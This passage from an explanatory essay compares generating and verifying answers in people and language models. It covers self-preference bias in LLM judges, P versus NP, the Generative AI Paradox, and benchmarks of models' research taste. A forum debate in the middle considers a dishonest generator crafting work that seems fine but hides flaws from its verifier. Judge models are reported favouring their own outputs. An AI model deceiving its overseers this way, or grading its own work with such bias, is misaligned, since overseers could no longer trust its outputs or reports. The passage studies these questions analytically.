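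Familiarity with the parts of a pair seems to have led to mistakes about the whole. The same weakness could have let models accept any combination of an invented drug and disease in Davidson and colleagues' experiment. The 53% figure needs some caution, though, because the paper describes 20 objects, 20 locations and 400 studied pairs at this level. That is every possible combination, and the paper does not make clear where the new ones came from. Errors also increased during the test, from 13% of new combinations near the start to 65% near the end. A long input full of similar names may have caused errors regardless of the number of pairs per name.

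### A preference for predictable text

A natural counterpart of familiarity in a language model is how predictable a text is to it. Researchers usually measure this by perplexity, which is low when the model gives each successive word a high probability. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether this makes models favour their own writing. They had eight models judge pairs of responses from 33,000 conversations in which a person had already compared the two. When people preferred GPT-4's response to another model's, GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time. When they preferred the other response, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. This 52-point difference was the largest among the eight models, three of which were slightly biased against their own responses.

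Models might rate predictable text highly because it is better, so Wataoka and colleagues compared the models' choices with people's at each level of perplexity. Four of the six models they could test favoured predictable responses more strongly than people did, whether or not the model had written the response. The researchers conclude that self-preference may be a preference for predictable text. They could not calculate perplexity for GPT-4, the model with the strongest bias, so they did not test this explanation on it. Later versions of Llama also favoured predictable text more than people did.

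In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied a related preference, for responses from the same family of models. Judges from four families made 9,312 comparisons and never judged their own responses. A judge may often choose its own family's responses because they are better, so the researchers tested whether each family did better with its own judge than with the other three. All four families did better with their own judge, by an average of 6.7 percentage points.

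Judge models gave each token in a response from their own family about twice the probability they gave to tokens in responses from other families. When the researchers controlled for predictability, the judges' preference for their own family's responses shrank by 61%. The researchers do not claim that predictability causes the preference. Models from the same family have similar training, which could give them similar writing styles and similar preferences.

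Several other results from 2026 suggest that predictability is only part of the explanation:

- *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared only the quarter of responses that each judge found most predictable. Judges still favoured their own work in programming, with a ratio of 1.48 where 1 means no preference, but hardly at all in health questions, where the ratio was 1.03.
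- *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found only a modest correlation, of about −0.3 to −0.4, between a judge's preferences and the difference in perplexity between two answers.
- *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that scores changed when a label said that the judge or another model had written the text. The text itself was identical, so its familiarity cannot explain the change.

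*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Telling the judges who had written each answer reduced this bias by only about 8%.

People and models can therefore both favour what is familiar, but the cause may be different. A statement becomes familiar to a person through exposure, whereas a response can be highly predictable to a model that has never seen it, because the model tends to write that way. The evidence also differs. Hasher and colleagues changed how familiar statements were by repeating them, while the perplexity results are correlations.

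Most of these judges were also deciding which response was better, and many of the responses differed more in style than in accuracy. For example, one prompt asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4's response began by explaining that it could not see any objects, and GPT-4 preferred this to a response that went straight to the list. Whether the same preference makes models accept false statements is a separate question. If it does, it would affect self-checking most, because a model's own mistakes are usually wrong answers that it finds predictable.

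## Answers that were never stored

Someone who recognises a word from a list matches it to a stored memory. A new proof, program or research plan has no stored counterpart, because nobody has written it before. People and models can still judge it, sometimes more easily than they could have produced it, and that advantage must come from something other than recognition.

### Facts, calculations and taste

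Davidson and colleagues divide the gaps between generation and verification into factual, computational and aesthetic ones. "Is Ouagadougou the capital of Burkina Faso?" is a factual question, and someone who has never come across the capital's name cannot check it by thinking harder. "Does 7 × 13 equal 91?" is a computational question. Anyone who remembers how to multiply can check it by adding 7 × 10 = 70 and 7 × 3 = 21, even if they have never seen this product before.

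Finding the factors of 91 takes longer than checking them, because someone who starts from 91 has to try 2, 3 and 5 before reaching 7. The difference grows with the size of the numbers. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but recovering the primes from their product is so hard that common forms of encryption depend on it.

Davidson and colleagues trace the computational gap to the distinction between P and NP. Roughly, P contains the problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP contains those whose solutions it can check quickly. They write that for many problems, generating a solution is "provably harder" than checking one. That claim is too strong for problems in NP, because nobody has proved that P and NP are different.

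A stored answer can explain the gap only for factual questions, and even there the advantage seems limited to facts that a model has partly learned. In calculation, memory supplies the method rather than the answer. Davidson and colleagues cite work by Ruis and others suggesting that models reasoning through a procedure draw on a large, scattered set of training examples rather than a few identifiable ones. But a model may have seen "91 = 7 × 13" many times and recognise it, so a fair test of checking by calculation needs numbers that are unlikely to appear in training text.

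The aesthetic gap is the hardest to study. People can admire Shakespeare without being able to write like him, and models sometimes rate a stronger model's output above their own without being able to match it. Memory of the particular work can't explain this, since a reader can admire a sonnet on first reading. Having read other sonnets presumably helps, but that is more like learning a skill than recognising an item. There is no answer key, so researchers usually have to compare a model's judgements with people's. A model that rates text only by how predictable it is will seem to have good taste whenever people like the same text.

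### When many answers are right

Most questions in memory experiments have one right answer, but essays, programs and research plans can be good in many ways. Chandak and colleagues argue that generation gets easier as the number of right answers grows, because the generator needs only one of them, while a verifier has to tell all of the right answers from all of the wrong ones. In their darts analogy, a bigger board is easier to hit, but it may be no easier to say exactly where its edge is.

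In their more formal version, someone guesses at random and checks each guess with a perfect verifier. If |A| of the |S| possible answers are right, finding one takes |S| / |A| guesses on average. A lock with a four-digit code takes 10,000 guesses on average if one code opens it, and ten if 1,000 codes do.

This method can't make generation easier than verification, since it always involves checking at least one answer. Generation can be easier only if the generator can find an answer that hardly needs checking. For example, someone asked to name an English word that does not appear in *Pride and Prejudice* can safely say "helicopter", because the novel was published in 1813. But someone asked whether "cucumber" appears would need a copy of the book or an exceptional memory of it. The word does appear, in a scene where two of the Bennet sisters dress a salad. Generation is easier here because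 only the generator can avoid doubtful words.

A question with many right answers can still be easy to verify. As Chandak and colleagues point out, there are infinitely many odd numbers, but anyone can check whether a number is odd by looking at its last digit. The difficulty depends on how hard it is to tell right from wrong in borderline cases, and on whether the verifier will encounter any.

### The Generative AI Paradox

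If models can produce good work without being able to judge it, they reverse the usual human pattern. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2024) similarly argued that people nearly always need to understand a kind of work before they can produce it at an expert level, whereas models learn to produce it directly and may not acquire the same understanding.

"The Generative AI Paradox" tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and people on 13 sets of language tasks, including dialogue, summaries and common-sense questions. In one version of each task, they wrote a response, which paid online workers judged for correctness, and in the other they had to pick the correct response from a list. On ten of the 13 sets, at least one of the models did better than people at writing responses but worse at picking them, and on seven sets both models did.

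The models had particular trouble when the wrong answers were hard to tell from the right one. When GPT-4 had to pick the right summary of a news article, it scored 100% if the wrong summaries were clearly off topic and 19% if they were subtly wrong. People did well in both cases.

West and colleagues also asked models about their own writing. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three people spent years sketching designs for a house, then answered that the story mentioned only one design. The story was still in the model's input, so this was a mistake in reading rather than memory. The researchers assumed people would answer such questions about their own stories almost perfectly, but did not test this.

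The hypothesis compares models with people, so the result is less of a reversal than it sounds. A model could be better at picking answers than at writing them and still fit the hypothesis, as long as people who write equally well are even better at picking. In the image tests, accuracy was higher for picking than for generating, although the two tasks used different models.

The written tasks may also have had many acceptable responses, while each list contained one right option, so it is risky to compare a model's two scores directly. But people faced the same difference, so it does not explain why they were better at picking.

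GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now very old, and later work on images has had mixed results. *GuessBench* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded 80% of the time when asked to draw an object as a Minecraft build, a structure made of blocks, but identified only 40% of such builds. The comparison, which used 100 sets of builds, probably favours generation, because many drawings would do for a given word, while each build had a particular answer.

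*GENIUS* (2026) found the opposite when it turned image-generation tasks into questions about what the image should show. Models often answered correctly but then failed to produce a matching image. *GIR-Bench* (2025) offers a possible explanation for systems that combine a language model with an image generator. The language model may work out what to draw but pass on only a compressed version, which loses details such as the exact number of objects. If so, the failure comes from a bottleneck between the system's parts, which is quite different from a person failing to find a word in memory.

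### Arguments about verification in general

These results make it hard to defend a general rule that verification is easier than generation. The person who started a discussion on an online AI safety forum questioned whether such a rule makes sense even in theory. They argued that people take the idea from P and NP, but that NP by definition excludes problems whose solutions are hard to check. It is unsurprising that checking is usually easier than solving for the problems that remain.

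The counterexample was a program that eventually stops. Writing one is easy, since a program can print a word and end. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

Several people replied that this compares generating an easy example with judging the hardest ones. Anyone can make a pile of sand more than six inches tall by making one twice that height. Someone who receives a pile barely over six inches may need precise instruments to check it, but they could ask for a taller one. Similarly, a customer who cannot tell whether a program stops can send it back and ask for one that obviously does.

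The other side answered that sending work back offers little protection against deception. A dishonest programmer would look for a program that seems obviously fine but isn't, and the customer would have to guard against every trick because the programmer needs only one to work.

Defenders of verification replied that security holes in code are hard to discover but usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed them out, and that AI systems could do the pointing out. A sceptic objected that confirming and fixing one hole after another never shows that none are left. Another sceptic argued that if some flaws are hard to confirm even after someone points them out, people would mostly fail to notice them, so the lack of known examples proves little.

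Some of the disagreement was about what the verifier receives. If someone multiplies two large primes and hands over only the product, the recipient may find it very hard to confirm that the number has exactly two prime factors. The check is easy if they also receive the primes. In complexity theory, verification usually means the easier version, in which a proof comes with the answer. By that definition, verification never has to be harder than generation, because a verifier could ignore the proof and repeat the generator's method.

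Both sides are largely right, but about different tasks. Judging an arbitrary candidate without supporting evidence can be much harder than producing a good one, but judging is usually easier than producing when the candidate comes with a proof and the judge is free to reject anything unclear. The memory experiments resemble the harder task in that people judge a word on its own. However, they can compare the word with something stored in memory, whereas a person who receives an unfamiliar program has no such memory to use.

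A verifier that is free to reject unclear work will also reject some good work. Rejection helps only when the generator can supply something clearer. A mathematician can usually add steps to a proof, but nobody can prove in advance that a research project will succeed.

### Judging research proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts, each describing a problem. Ten researchers, four per prompt, scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each, one researcher felt strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points above the other.

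Claude Fable 5 did best, agreeing with that researcher on 60% of the pairs, and the lowest-scoring model agreed on about 41%. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree on 77%. Guessing between two options would give 50% agreement, and correcting for this lowers the scores to 20% for Fable 5 and 54% for people. Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so Fable 5 was only slightly above chance, and no other model was clearly above chance.

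Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, but both scored near chance here.

Some of the errors seem to come from using the wrong standard. Baig and colleagues gave the models the same instructions as the researchers, which said not to focus on how well a proposal answered its prompt. The models often judged proposals this way anyway, especially when both answered the same prompt. On the 18 pairs that shared a prompt, removing it raised the models' scores by 17 points. On the other 74 pairs, Fable 5 scored 69%. If that figure and its overall 60% come from the same conditions, it got only about four of the 18 right, when guessing would have got about nine.

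Swapping the order of the two proposals could also change the probability that a model gave to its preferred one by up to 25 percentage points. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, but most other models did not benefit consistently.

The selection for confidence kept the pairs on which people were most likely to agree, so the human figure of 77% is not an estimate of how well researchers judge proposals in general. Before the discussions, and without that selection, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. A critic in an online discussion of *TASTE* pointed out that the models were never given the chance to discuss their judgements, and one of the researchers behind the test accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked the proposals over.

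The test also measures agreement with researchers' preferences, which may not match how the projects would have turned out. A larger test would not necessarily solve this. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals based on conference submissions, but it also relies on opinions, in this case reviewers' soundness scores.

*TASTE* cannot show whether models judge research better or worse than they produce it, because it does not measure how well they produce it. Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals, whichever model was judging. Even for Opus 4.6, there is no obvious way to compare the average quality of its proposals with the share of pairs on which it agreed with a researcher. A fair comparison would need to measure both abilities on a common scale, such as how often a model writes a proposal that experts would fund and how often it can identify one.

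Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten known faults in models, such as deception and sycophancy, and the best of these methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers. The agents had a clear target because existing benchmarks could measure whether each method worked, whereas the models in *TASTE* had to judge plans from the text alone. Together, these results therefore don't show that models propose research better than they judge it.

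Models also do well when they can learn from results as they go. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. The model being tested designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them and reported the results, and the model then decided what to try next. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less computing to match the best human expert on each problem, by an estimated factor of 2.3 (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37).

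This suggests that designing experiments and interpreting their results may be easier for models than predicting which written plan an expert will prefer, but the two tests differ in too many other ways to be sure. Sherburn has kept the problems private so that future models cannot learn the answers during training and recall them instead of doing the research.
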